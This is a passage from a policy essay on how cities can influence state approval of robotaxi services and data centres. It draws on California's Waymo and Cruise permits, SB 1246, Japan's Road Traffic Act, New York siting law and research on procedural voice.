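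| Duty to answer | Written reasons for rejecting each objection | Reject them all, if a court would accept the reasons |
| Local seats | Votes on the deciding body | Outvote the local members |
| Default conditions | Local terms that apply unless the regulator finds cause to reject them | Reject a term on grounds the law allows |

Most of these measures are weak on their own. A town with party status still needs an engineer to challenge a company's noise study, and without the company's records the engineer can only estimate the noise.

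An intervenor is an outside party that joins a regulator's case. Intervenor funding helps because everyone nearby can benefit from a good case without paying for it. Suppose a data centre's noise would cost 300 households $10,000 each, or $3 million in total. Quieter equipment would halve that harm, and a $90,000 study would raise the chance that the regulator orders it from 10% to 40%. The study is worth $450,000 to the neighbours (30% of $1.5 million), or $1,500 per household, and would cost each household only $300. But a household that refuses to contribute would benefit just as much, so the neighbours may never raise the money.

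City agencies in Washington, D.C. have a strong duty to respond to neighbourhood advice. Residents elect neighbourhood commissions that advise the agencies on matters such as zoning and licences, and the agencies must give this advice "great weight". An agency must address each of a commission's concerns in writing and explain why it did or did not find the advice persuasive.

Under section 10(j) of the Federal Power Act, a hydroelectric dam's licence must by default include the conditions that state and federal wildlife agencies recommend. The licensing commission can leave out a condition only if it finds that the condition conflicts with the law and publishes its reasons. If the evidence is unclear, the condition stays, whereas an objector in an ordinary proceeding would usually lose.

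### California's two approvals

Two state agencies approve a robotaxi service in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars can use public roads, and in which areas and conditions. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then decides whether the company can charge passengers. It mainly examines a Passenger Safety Plan, which covers matters such as emergencies, complaints and service for disabled people. Cities can enforce traffic law, but they do not approve either permit.

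Anybody can protest to the CPUC within 20 days of an application, but only on certain grounds, such as a factual error or a breach of the CPUC's own orders. A protest cannot rest on policy objections or reopen an earlier decision. In 2020 the CPUC had set the criteria for all paid robotaxi services and declined to give cities authority over them, so a city that objected to a particular service could not contest the most important questions. In 2023 the CPUC acknowledged that the industry had changed significantly since 2020.

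### San Francisco's objections

Waymo applied in December 2022 to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. The city asked for more time to prepare and got until January 30. Its transport agency (SFMTA) and two other local bodies did not oppose a commercial service but wanted it to expand in steps. They wanted the service to avoid downtown and peak hours at first, the fleet to grow at a limited rate, and the public to see new performance data for at least 30 days before each expansion.

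Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission ruled that the city's objections were about policy and treated its protest as an ordinary comment. The commission still answered the city's main points in its *Resolution Approving Waymo LLC’s Application* (2023). It agreed that cars stopping in unsafe places were a concern and promised to improve data reporting. But it would not change the area and hours that the DMV had approved, and it set no limit on the fleet.

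The city's biggest difficulty was getting evidence. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 915 (Cortese)* (2024), an analysis for state legislators, the city knew of the blocked streets it reported only from emergency calls and social media. The companies had claimed confidentiality for their operating data, so the public saw redacted versions. In May 2023 the city sent the CPUC reports of new incidents involving firefighters and other emergency crews. The CPUC found them concerning but called them "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change its decision. It wanted systematic evidence, but the city could not see the data needed to provide it. With access to the records, the city might have proved its case or discovered that it was wrong.

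The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that the city's opposition won a two-month delay. On August 10, 2023, the CPUC voted 3–1 to approve paid, round-the-clock service by Waymo and its rival Cruise. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) points out that both companies could already give free driverless rides at any hour. If the CPUC had refused, they could have kept running their cars without charging fares, so even a win there would not have given the city everything it wanted.

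### The lawsuit

Six days later, the city asked the CPUC to suspend Waymo's approval while it sought a rehearing. In December, the city went to the state Court of Appeal. The insurance trade group NAMIC reported that the city also petitioned the state Supreme Court, alleging that the CPUC had refused to review the environmental effects.

The Court of Appeal upheld Waymo's permit on January 14, 2025. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that courts give the CPUC's findings a "strong presumption" of correctness. The city had argued that driverless cars crashed more often than human drivers, but the judges rejected the city's crash figure because it came from limited data and did not account for differences such as rural driving, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo’s San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court’s Safety Nod* (2025).

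The judges were probably right about the crash rate, given later data on Waymo's safety. The city had a much better case on emergency access. Its fire department reported at least 85 incidents between January 2023 and February 2024 in which driverless cars interfered with its work. A regulator required to answer each objection separately could have rejected the crash estimate and still added a condition about fire scenes.

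Other local governments also failed to stop Waymo's next expansion. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved service in parts of Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula in March 2024, and the full commission affirmed the approval in June after several local bodies asked for a review. Los Angeles's transport department sought a rehearing, arguing among other things that the approval procedure was inadequate, according to a commission order.

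### Senate Bill 915

Cities also asked the legislature for power of their own. State senator Dave Cortese's Senate Bill 915, as first proposed, would have given local governments something close to a veto. In a resolution, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors supported a version that barred any service from starting until the local government had passed an ordinance authorising it.

By June 2024 the bill had passed the Senate 26–9 in a weaker form. It let cities of at least 250,000 people cap the number of vehicles, restrict their hours and set maximum fares. Smaller neighbouring cities could adopt similar rules, but no city could ban the safe operation of driverless cars. The bill also required service for wheelchair users equivalent to that for other passengers.

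The Assembly committee's analysis raised reasonable doubts about these powers. Limits on hours make sense for taxi drivers, who get tired, but not for software. A citywide cap restricts cars even where there is no congestion, whereas a charge for driving in crowded areas would target the problem. Cities could also set fines with no maximum, which might tempt them to write tickets for revenue.

The bill did not become law. According to Government Technology, the head of the industry's trade association had objected that companies might face different rules in adjacent cities, and Cortese planned to reintroduce the bill. In September 2025, the Los Angeles transport department's *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) still recommended that the city support bills for local control.

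### San Diego's resolution

San Diego's transit agency, which runs the city's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis, ran into the same procedural problem in 2026. In January its board decided to protest to both state agencies and to ask the legislature to let communities vote on driverless services, according to the Times of San Diego (2026). The DMV had already approved Waymo's larger Southern California territory two months earlier.

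The transit agency protested to the California Public Utilities Commission that stalled cars could block trolley tracks, that Waymo would hurt the taxi trade, and that local governments should have a say. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), commission staff rejected the protest on August 14 without deciding whether these objections had merit. They referred vehicle safety to the DMV, and competition with taxis and local control to a separate proceeding on general robotaxi policy. The referrals were legally correct, but they left the agency with no place in this case to raise its main concerns.

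The protest may have had a small effect. The transit agency had mentioned a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco that left Waymo cars blocking streets. In May, CPUC staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during such disruptions, and Waymo described its procedures. The CPUC did not say what prompted the question.

On September 14, a month after the approval, San Diego's city council unanimously urged the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026)). The proposed resolution also called for protection for workers and supported a federal bill on coordination with emergency services, according to KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026). The resolution could not bind the state. Local transport officials were still asking for more control in November, after an incident at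 a trolley station (Murga's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026)).

### Senate Bill 1246

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246, another bill by Cortese, which finally gave cities some of what they wanted from the legislature. It deals with emergencies rather than permits. Conklin (2026) argues for it on behalf of the League of California Cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. During the December outage, driverless cars reportedly stalled more than 1,500 times in San Francisco, and dispatchers waited up to 53 minutes for help from the company.

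The law takes effect in July 2028. According to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by San Francisco's county transport authority, companies will have to:

- let emergency officials shut down or move a car remotely
- send a local technician when those officials ask for one
- tell cities and counties when an outage affects their vehicles
- report response times to the state every quarter
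- use remote drivers who are in the United States and hold US licences.

A company can be fined up to $10,000 per vehicle if a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician. Cities and counties can sue companies that break the law. This is a real gain, and it addresses San Francisco's best-supported complaint. But it will come five and a half years after the city's protest, and the outage probably did more to bring it about than anything the city told the CPUC. Cities still have no say in how many cars operate or where.

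### Japan's mayors

Japan gives municipalities a modest role at an earlier stage. Since April 2023, its Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services that have a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, the civilian body that oversees the police. Article 75-13 requires, among other conditions, that the service carry people or goods in a way that improves the convenience or welfare of local residents. Before granting a permit, the commission must hear the views of the mayor of each municipality on the route on that condition.

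The mayor has no veto, unlike Transport for London under the British law. Article 75-13 does not require the commission to give written reasons when it disagrees with the mayor. The article also does not guarantee taxi drivers or disabled passengers a hearing of their own, so they depend on the mayor to pass on their concerns.

Even so, the rule has an advantage over California's procedure because the Japanese commission has to decide on local benefit, among other things, so a mayor's evidence about it is always relevant. Even if San Diego's transit agency had shown that Waymo would make local transport worse, CPUC staff would still have had to approve the company's safety plan if it was complete and adequate. Adding local benefit to the permit criteria may therefore matter as much as giving the city another chance to speak.

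### New York's siting process

New York has gone further for power plants. Article 10 of its Public Service Law, passed in 2011, created a board of five state officials and two residents of the host area to decide on the siting of plants of 25 megawatts or more. The two residents could defeat a project only if at least two of the officials joined them. Wisconsin's waste board, by contrast, cannot impose an award unless at least two of its three local members agree.

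The developer also had to pay for local participation. It owed $350 per megawatt before applying, up to $200,000, and $1,000 per megawatt with the application, up to $400,000. For a 200-megawatt plant, this came to $270,000, which municipalities and residents' groups could spend on experts and lawyers. The early payment was sensible because developers settle much of a project's design before they apply.

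Local laws also applied as default conditions, which the board could set aside only if it found a particular law unreasonably burdensome given the available technology or the cost to electricity customers. A town with a strict noise limit did not have to justify the limit again.

Approvals under Article 10 were slow, and in 2020 the state moved large solar and wind farms to a new siting office with no local members. Developers still pay $1,000 per megawatt into a fund for local parties, and the office publishes draft permit conditions for comment. If the comments raise a substantial issue, the office must hold a hearing with evidence and witnesses. But it can now set aside a local law that it finds unreasonably burdensome given the state's climate targets and the project's environmental benefits. If the office misses its deadline, normally a year after the application is complete, the developer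 gets the permit automatically.

The change shows how much a local law's protection depends on which reasons the regulator may use to override it. A noise limit can survive a test that weighs it against available technology but fail one that weighs it against a statewide target. If a state copied the process for data centres and let the regulator cite national competitiveness, local laws could remain the default but have no force in practice. The state should also leave out automatic approval, which could let a regulator give a developer what it wanted without answering anybody.

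A fee like New York's would be easy to apply to AI deployments. At New York's rate, a 500-megawatt data centre would provide $500,000, a large sum for a rural county but a small one for the developer. California's scheme pays intervenors in cases about electricity, gas, water and telephone companies, but it does not cover robotaxis and generally excludes local governments. San Francisco could pay its own lawyers and analysts, but a small city on a new robotaxi route probably could not.

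### Experiments on voice

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether people value having a say when it does not control the result. In early experiments by John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and their colleagues, students playing a business game were accused of cheating. Whether they won or lost, they thought a trial was fairer when each side presented its own case than when the court controlled the investigation.

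Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, tested whether having a say makes a procedure seem fairer even when it cannot influence the decision. They gave 179 students a task and set a target for how much work each should do. Some students gave their opinion before the target was set. Others gave it after learning the target, when it could no longer change. The rest had no chance to comment. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke too late still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke. A feeling of control explained only part of the difference.

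This suggests that people value the respect shown by listening to them, as well as the chance to win. But a student given a work target has little at stake and no history with the experimenter. Residents who expect to live beside a data centre for 30 years may react differently, especially if officials have already misled them.

Even so, having a say can make people more dissatisfied. In *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity*, Folger, Rosenfield and colleagues (1979) found this among people who received a poor outcome and learned that somebody else also thought it unfair. Those who had spoken were more dissatisfied than those who had not. Residents at a public hearing usually have many neighbours who can tell them that the outcome is unfair. Tom Tyler's 1987 study of Chicago residents' experiences with police and courts found that speaking without controlling the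 decision helped mainly when people believed that the authority had considered what they said.

A fair procedure also has only a limited effect on whether people accept a result they dislike. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) combined many experiments on both hypothetical and real decisions. Procedures had some effect on acceptance, but whether people got the outcome they wanted mattered far more. A regulator should not expect a better hearing to turn opponents of a data centre into supporters.

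### Evidence from energy projects

People also care about influence in field studies, though these are weaker evidence of cause and effect than experiments. *Reconsidering Barriers to Wind Power Projects* (Firestone, Hoen and colleagues, 2018) used a national survey of 1,705 people living within about five miles of American wind turbines, and focused on those who had known about their local project before construction. These residents were more likely to call the planning process fair if the developer had been open, the community could influence the result and they had a say themselves. Openness had the largest effect. Residents who thought the process was fair also tended to like the project more, but liking the turbines may have led them to remember the process more kindly.

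The timing of participation matters too. The title of Elmallah and Rand's (2022) study of American wind planning, *"After the leases are signed, it's a done deal"*, comes from a complaint that the important choices are made before the public process begins. Similarly, the DMV had already approved a territory when San Diego's transit agency protested about it.

In *Voice Is Not Enough*, Ulbig (2008) found that people who felt they had a voice in government trusted it more if they also felt they had influence. People who felt they had a voice but no influence trusted it little more, and sometimes less, than people who felt they had no voice. This is again a correlation, and distrustful people may be quicker to conclude that nobody is listening. But it fits the laboratory finding that having a say can increase frustration.

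### The charge of participation for show

Critics can use this evidence against any arrangement short of a veto:

1. People are readier to accept a decision after they have had a say, even if the say changed nothing.
2. Regulators and companies know this.
3. They can therefore use a hearing to win acceptance for a decision they have already made.
4. Communities should refuse to take part and should fight elsewhere.

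The first premise is true in some laboratory settings but unreliable outside them, because residents can often tell when officials have stopped listening. The third premise describes a real temptation, which Arnstein called tokenism on her ladder of participation. Its main lesson is that nobody should judge a procedure by how satisfied the participants feel, because the students who gave their opinions too late to have any influence still felt better treated.

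Refusing to take part sometimes works. Braintree's committee left the negotiations over an incinerator and won through state politics, and California's cities got more from the legislature than from the CPUC. But Braintree had an election for governor to exploit, and Senate Bill 1246 took years and a citywide breakdown. Staying away can also weaken a later court challenge, because courts often refuse to consider an objection that nobody raised with the regulator.

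A say can also improve the permit, not just make residents feel better. Firefighters, for example, know how often a stalled car blocks a hydrant, and a regulator that learns this before issuing a permit can account for it. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject a procedure that cannot change a permit, but not every procedure in which the regulator has the last word.

### Tests for a real say

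The existing requirements of the weaker standard, which covers decisions that a community cannot block, provide three tests of whether the community has a real say: whether it gets early notice, the means to prepare a case (including access to the company's data) and a written answer with reasons. A fourth test is whether, over a series of cases, local evidence has sometimes changed the terms the regulator approved.

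| Test | California's robotaxi approvals | Japan's mayoral hearing | New York's siting office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Too late to affect the area and hours at the CPUC | Before the permit | Before the final permit, with draft conditions to comment on |
| Resources | No funding, and redacted data | No funding in the permit rule | $1,000 per megawatt from the developer |
| Written reasons | Yes, but often only that an objection was out of order | Article 75-13 does not require them | The office must justify setting aside a local law |
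| Changed terms | No limits on San Francisco's fleet, area or hours | Unclear | Unclear |

California could pass these tests without giving cities a veto. The DMV and CPUC could hold one joint proceeding before either agency approved a new territory, so that neither could refer an objection to the other. A fee on the company would pay for the city's analysts, who could see confidential data if they agreed not to publish it. The city could then propose conditions on emergency access, stopping places and data sharing. Each condition would become part of the permit unless the state found in writing that it made the cars less safe, conflicted with state law or cost far more than the harm it prevented.

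In 2023, the CPUC rejected San Francisco's requests partly because the city's evidence was too thin. With thin evidence on both sides, the default rule would have kept a condition about fire scenes in place until better data arrived. To stop a city from using a tiny fleet cap as a ban, the legislature would have to list the subjects that local conditions may cover and forbid outright bans, as the later version of Senate Bill 915 did.

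The fourth test is the hardest to apply. A regulator could publish every local request alongside its decision and reasons, but counting the successful requests can mislead. Officials might accept eight trivial requests and reject the two that mattered. The count also excludes changes that a company may make in response to local concerns before it applies. San Francisco's transport agency said that Waymo had sought the city's advice for several years and that many details of its application reflected the city's concerns.

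A long run of failed requests is more informative. Suppose each request has only a 5% chance of persuading a fair-minded regulator. If the requests are independent, the chance that such a regulator would reject 60 in a row is 0.95^60, or just under 5%. A regulator with that record would need to explain it. Cities often repeat each other's requests, though, so the count should include each distinct issue only once, and it might take many years to reach 60.

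## Local powers after approval

Having a say in the permit process matters less if the deployment soon becomes very different from the one the regulator approved. A robotaxi company, for example, can replace the software in all its cars within days.

### Fifty cars become two thousand

Suppose a city agrees to 50 robotaxis that run one driving system, and three years later it has 2,000 that run another. Each car drives 100 miles a day. The first system blocked an emergency crew once every 200,000 miles, so the original fleet did this about every 40 days. The new system does it half as often per mile, but the larger fleet drives 200,000 miles a day, so it blocks a crew every two days, twenty times as often as before.

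The city did not consent to this fleet, because consent applies to a specific proposal and the city agreed to a much smaller one. The company can fairly reply that software improvements shouldn't require a vote, since waiting for permission would also delay safety fixes. The practical problem is deciding which changes are large enough to need new approval.

Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the deployment rules that the state approved in April 2026, a company must reapply before it changes the area, the hours, the type of road, the vehicle model or the level of automation. It must also reapply to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour or to drop a restriction, such as one on driving in bad weather. Most applicants must submit an updated safety case and drive 25,000 test miles.

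The list of changes that need fresh approval does not include fleet size or software updates, so a company could go from 50 cars to 2,000 with a new driving system if the model, area and hours stayed the same. The DMV can suspend a company for failing to disclose its cars' functions, which might cover a completely new capability. Permits have no end date. When companies apply, they must tell local authorities the roads, hours and starting date, but not the number of cars.

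California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the DMV collects software version numbers on its testing forms so that it can trace risks to particular versions. This helps the DMV find the cause of a problem, but does not let it decide whether to allow an update before the update reaches the street.

A data centre can change in a similar way. Suppose a building holds 1,000 racks of computers that use 20 kilowatts each, or 20 megawatts in total. If the owner replaces them with 1,000 racks that use 100 kilowatts each, the building needs 100 megawatts. Almost all of that power turns into heat, so the building also needs about five times as much cooling, which can increase noise or water use. A permit that limits only floor area would not cover this change, but one that limits electrical load would. AI Now Institute's *Key Considerations for Policymaking on Data Centers*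 lists "capacity commitments" among its local energy rules.

### Reversibility and staged approval

Engineers design a nuclear waste repository to hold its contents for many thousands of years. Retrieving the waste may be possible, but no community would rely on that when deciding whether to accept it, so a veto before construction matters a great deal. By contrast, a regulator can take a robotaxi fleet off one street or all of them in a day. A data centre falls between the two, because the building is hard to remove but its owner can reduce the load or switch off a generator.

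Under staged approval, the regulator allows a small fleet of cars first and a larger one only if the first performs well. In siting, a town has the most bargaining power just before its right to refuse expires, but under staged approval the company needs approval again at each step. If 1,500 more cars would each earn the company $20,000 a year, it stands to gain $30 million a year by fixing whatever is holding up the next step.

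Staged approval also lets residents judge a service after they have seen it, so their opinion is better informed than in any vote before launch. For people worried about stalled cars or blocked ambulances, it could therefore serve much of the same purpose as a veto over where a facility is built.

It does less for people who object to the first car, such as a taxi driver who expects to lose work. It gives a city leverage only if the city controls the next step or can at least give evidence to whoever does. A fleet also becomes harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. CBS News reported that Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. Some of those riders may have sold their cars, and some taxi drivers will have found other jobs. The first review should therefore come early, while the fleet is still easy to withdraw.

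### How fast a fleet should grow

Each step in a fleet's growth needs a measure of performance, but small fleets produce little evidence about rare events. Suppose a city will accept at most one seriously blocked emergency crew per million miles. The company would have to drive about 3 million miles without an incident before the city could be 95% confident that it met this standard, because a fleet exactly at the limit would have a 5% chance (e⁻³) of doing the same. That would take 600 days with 50 cars each driving 100 miles a day, or 60 days with 500 cars.

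The first step should depend on common problems, such as stalled cars, and on the company's record in other cities. Later steps can depend on rarer problems. A major software change should restart at least part of the mileage count, since miles driven with the old software provide little evidence about faults in the new version. California's 25,000 test miles are too few to reliably reveal rare faults. A fault that appears once every 100,000 miles would have a 78% chance of not appearing during the test.

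Delay can also lead to more injuries. Holding a fleet at 500 cars instead of 2,000 for a month removes 4.5 million miles of driverless travel. If every robotaxi mile replaced a mile of human driving, the larger fleet would avoid about 14 more injury crashes at Waymo's published crash rates. The real number is probably lower, because about 44% of Waymo's miles in California in September 2025 were without a passenger, according to Planning Magazine's *As Robotaxis Arrive, Cities Face a New Transportation Challenge*. Human taxi drivers also travel empty, though. A city that wants slow growth should be able to say which problem it wants fixed first.

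### Cruise in 2023

San Francisco had asked for staged growth (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney applauds DMV decision*, 2023), but California's Public Utilities Commission approved unlimited service by Waymo and Cruise on August 10, 2023.

A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger. The DMV then got Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. Hull (2023) called this an order, while Mission Local (2023) reported it as a request that Cruise agreed to. The city got this cap on one company's fleet within days of losing its case for gradual growth.

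The cap did not prevent a worse accident. On October 2 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, leaving her with traumatic injuries, according to Smart Cities Dive. Capping the fleet reduces the chances of an accident, but the remaining cars can still have the same fault.

Cruise showed the DMV video of the collision without the part in which the car dragged the pedestrian. The suspension order, in a filing at the California Public Utilities Commission, states that the DMV learned of the dragging only from "another government agency", which the order does not name. The DMV received the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, effective immediately. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date.

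The DMV had rarely used such powers. According to an undated California State Assembly paper, it had acted against makers of driverless cars only twice. One of those actions followed an October 2021 crash in which a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign.

### Waymo's freeway ban in 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, the company paused the rides in May 2026 and filed a software recall in June after 13 incidents in construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area. The rides resumed later in the year.

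On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the agency cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo could still run driverless cars on city streets and test on freeways with a specialist on board.

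Waymo then also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Before it can return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable.

The DMV acted six days after the first November incident, compared with 22 days in the Cruise case. Cruise's missing video explains part of the difference. The narrower penalty may also have helped, since closing freeways to a company does not end its whole service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes targeted limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather as part of the new rules. Despite the DMV's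 faster action, the public did not learn of the freeway order until November 17.

### What local reports contributed

No published account shows that a city's report led to either decision. In the Cruise case, the unnamed agency might have been local, state or federal. San Francisco's earlier complaints may have made the DMV quicker to act, but this is a guess. The freeway incidents happened on state highways and involved a state police force. Videos by members of the public drew attention in both cases. SFist (2026) reports that media outlets linked the May pause to a post by a Bay Area rider whose car had sped through a closed construction site, although Waymo cited no specific incident.

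The 2026 rules define the role of local reports more clearly. Since July, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The section on these notices sets no fine. The DMV can also demand information from a company after a credible report from a local agency or the public, including one on social media. It doesn't have to do so, and a city has no right to a reply.

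Companies must give the DMV quarterly figures on mileage and stalled vehicles, but the deployment rules do not require them to send these to cities. NACTO advises cities to ask companies for:

- a map of the service area and the number of cars
- miles driven with and without passengers
- details of incidents
- where trips start and end.

It predicts that companies will refuse most of this unless a permit requires it. If they refuse, a city can use hotline complaints, police records and existing video footage, and add a robotaxi box to its crash forms.

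Austin tracks problems with robotaxis, although Texas bars it from regulating them. Planning Magazine reports that city staff have recorded 296 incidents on a public dashboard since 2023. Staff send the company the time and place of each problem and keep asking until a fix works, but the company can stop cooperating. This process costs little and lets everyone see the same list of incidents. However, the total includes concerns and near misses as well as collisions, and without mileage data nobody can tell whether the cars are getting better or worse.

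An independent local monitor with access to company records would be more reliable than video selected by the company. The Cruise case shows why a regulator should not depend on such video. California requires companies to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but Cruise left out events that happened after the collision. A monitor should be able to see the whole event and should report to both the city and the state, so that neither can ignore an inconvenient finding.

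### Triggers for a review

A trigger would require the state to act on local evidence. For example, the state might have to open a review whenever fire crews record nine or more blocked responses in a month. If it did not publish a decision within 30 days, the fleet could not grow until the decision was published.

The threshold should be set carefully because incidents vary by chance. If a fleet causes an average of four incidents a month and they occur independently, it has about a 2% chance of reaching nine in any month and a 23% chance of doing so at least once in a year. If the average doubles to eight, the chance is 41% in any month and 79% at least once in three months. An occasional false alarm is acceptable if it leads only to a review, but it would be a poor reason to shut down a service that people use to get to work. Automatic suspension should require something more serious,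 such as a death combined with missing data.

The trigger should count both total incidents, to measure the burden on fire crews, and incidents per mile, to show whether the software has become worse. A fire department that dislikes robotaxis might record every slight delay, so the monitor should check a sample of the reports.

In California, the DMV must lift a restriction once the company submits data showing, to the DMV's satisfaction, that it has fixed the problem. The company can demand a hearing on a restriction, but the rules include no step for cities to comment before the cars return. A two-week comment period for fire and police departments would be a small addition.

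### Emergency exclusion zones

California cities have direct control over driverless cars in one situation. Since July 2026, a local emergency official can close an area to them by sending companies an electronic message. Each company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, and the area stays closed for as long as the official specifies. Companies must also answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

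The city doesn't need a state regulator's agreement first, so it has something close to a temporary veto within the zone. This emergency power addresses San Francisco's complaint about fire scenes better than any hearing did. However, a stalled car may be unable to comply, and the power covers only public-safety incidents. A city that kept its whole centre closed for months would be using an emergency power to ban the service.

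### Powers that often survive preemption

Even where a state has taken over permits, cities usually keep ordinary powers over their streets, property and money:

| Power | Use with robotaxis | Use with data centres | Common limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerbs and street closures | Choose pick-up points, close streets for events | Set lorry routes during construction | The state may control the road |
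| Purchasing | Buy rides only from companies that serve wheelchair users | Buy computing only from companies that publish their water use | The company may not need the city's business |
| Public land | Set conditions in a depot lease | Decline to sell a site | Private land may be available nearby |
| Water and power | Set connection terms for charging depots | Increase supply in steps | Utilities may have a duty to serve |
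| Taxes and fees | Charge for kerb space and staff time | Refuse a tax rebate | State law may fix or cancel the tax |
| General noise rules | Limit night noise at depots | Limit noise from fans and generators | The state may exempt the project |

State law can remove a local power entirely. West Virginia's data centre law, for example, overrides even local noise rules. AI Now Institute notes that in many states a sales-tax exemption for data centres also cancels the local share of the tax. It warns that a fine of $1,000 per violation means little to companies this large, and prefers penalties such as revoking a building's occupancy permit.

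Eric Iwersen, the transport director of Tempe, Arizona, told Planning Magazine that kerb management is a key part of regulating where robotaxis can stop. The city manages over five and a half miles of kerb in its centre, and the Phoenix area has more than 700 driverless cars available to the public. Tempe also uses geofencing, sometimes in response to public feedback, to set virtual boundaries that keep cars out of an area or limit where they pick people up. Iwersen says robotaxis have neither increased nor reduced congestion there.

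Kerb rules give Tempe useful control over a bus lane or a crowded loading zone, but not over how many cars drive past. They are also easier to defend than many alternatives, because cities have long made them for taxis and delivery vans.

### When a local rule becomes a disguised ban

A city that cannot refuse a deployment may be tempted to pass rules that make it impossible in practice. Courts are generally more likely to strike down a local rule if it singles out the deployment, if no reasonable company could comply, or if it has little to do with the problem the city gives as its reason. Public statements by councillors that they want to keep the company out increase that risk. Decisions vary by state and depend heavily on the wording of the preemption law.

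Two disputes over gas drilling show how much the wording of state law matters. In *Wallach v. Town of Dryden* (2014), New York's highest court let towns use zoning to exclude drilling because state law overrode only local rules about how the industry operated, not those about land use. In *City of Longmont v. Colorado Oil and Gas Association* (2016), Colorado's Supreme Court struck down Longmont's ban on fracking because it conflicted with the state's interest in developing oil and gas. The court struck down Fort Collins's five-year moratorium the same day, so temporary measures can also be struck down.

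It is easy to check whether a fee matches a city's costs. If managing 2,000 robotaxis costs a city $2 million a year and they drive 73 million miles in that time, a charge of about 3 cents a mile covers the cost, while $2 a mile would look like a ban. NACTO recommends that cities study their costs, including the time firefighters spend on training and incidents. The study would also give the city evidence in court.

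Conditions on depots are harder to judge. NACTO suggests that cities use their approval of charging sites to obtain data on how the fleet performs. A condition about traffic at the depot's gate is ordinary land-use regulation, but a demand for citywide trip records could look like the local regulation of robotaxis that the state has forbidden. The city would have a better case for demanding those records if it were leasing out its own land.

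Hood County's decision to cut the share of a property that developers may cover from 50% to 10% is a close case. On the 2,100-acre Comanche Circle site, the rule would still allow 210 acres of buildings and paving, so it is not a ban on every data centre. Limits on paving are also a normal way to protect a lake from runoff. But the commissioners adopted this one after twice failing to pass a moratorium, and a developer would surely raise that in court.
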